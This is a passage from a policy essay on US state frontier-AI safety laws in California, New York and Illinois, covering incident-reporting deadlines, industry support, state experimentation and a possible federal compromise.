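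Companies also complain about a patchwork of state rules. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Such differences create work for lawyers but are modest so far, and the $500 million threshold exempts start-ups from most of the duties. The complaint would be much stronger if ten states each required different safety tests.

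State officials reply that they are acting because Congress hasn't. Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed Illinois's law that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois. Newsom made a similar argument for SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. This argument is hard to rebut when the proposed alternative is a ban on state laws with no federal safety rules to replace them, but less so if Congress offers a national standard at least as strict.

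The AI industry is divided over state regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's bill, which passed the state's House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. Anthropic was also an early supporter of SB 53, though it would prefer a consistent federal standard, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Large companies may find these laws easy to accept because they already publish safety frameworks. The laws can still be useful, because a company under pressure from a competitor might otherwise abandon its framework.

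States can also experiment. Illinois copied most of California's law and added audits, and other states can wait to see whether the auditors find anything before requiring audits themselves. A single federal rule would end such experiments, and any flaws in its design would apply nationwide.

Under their existing statutes, California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if it also required independent audits. As a compromise, the federal government could therefore give developers a single set of procedures and leave states the power to sue companies that ignore them.
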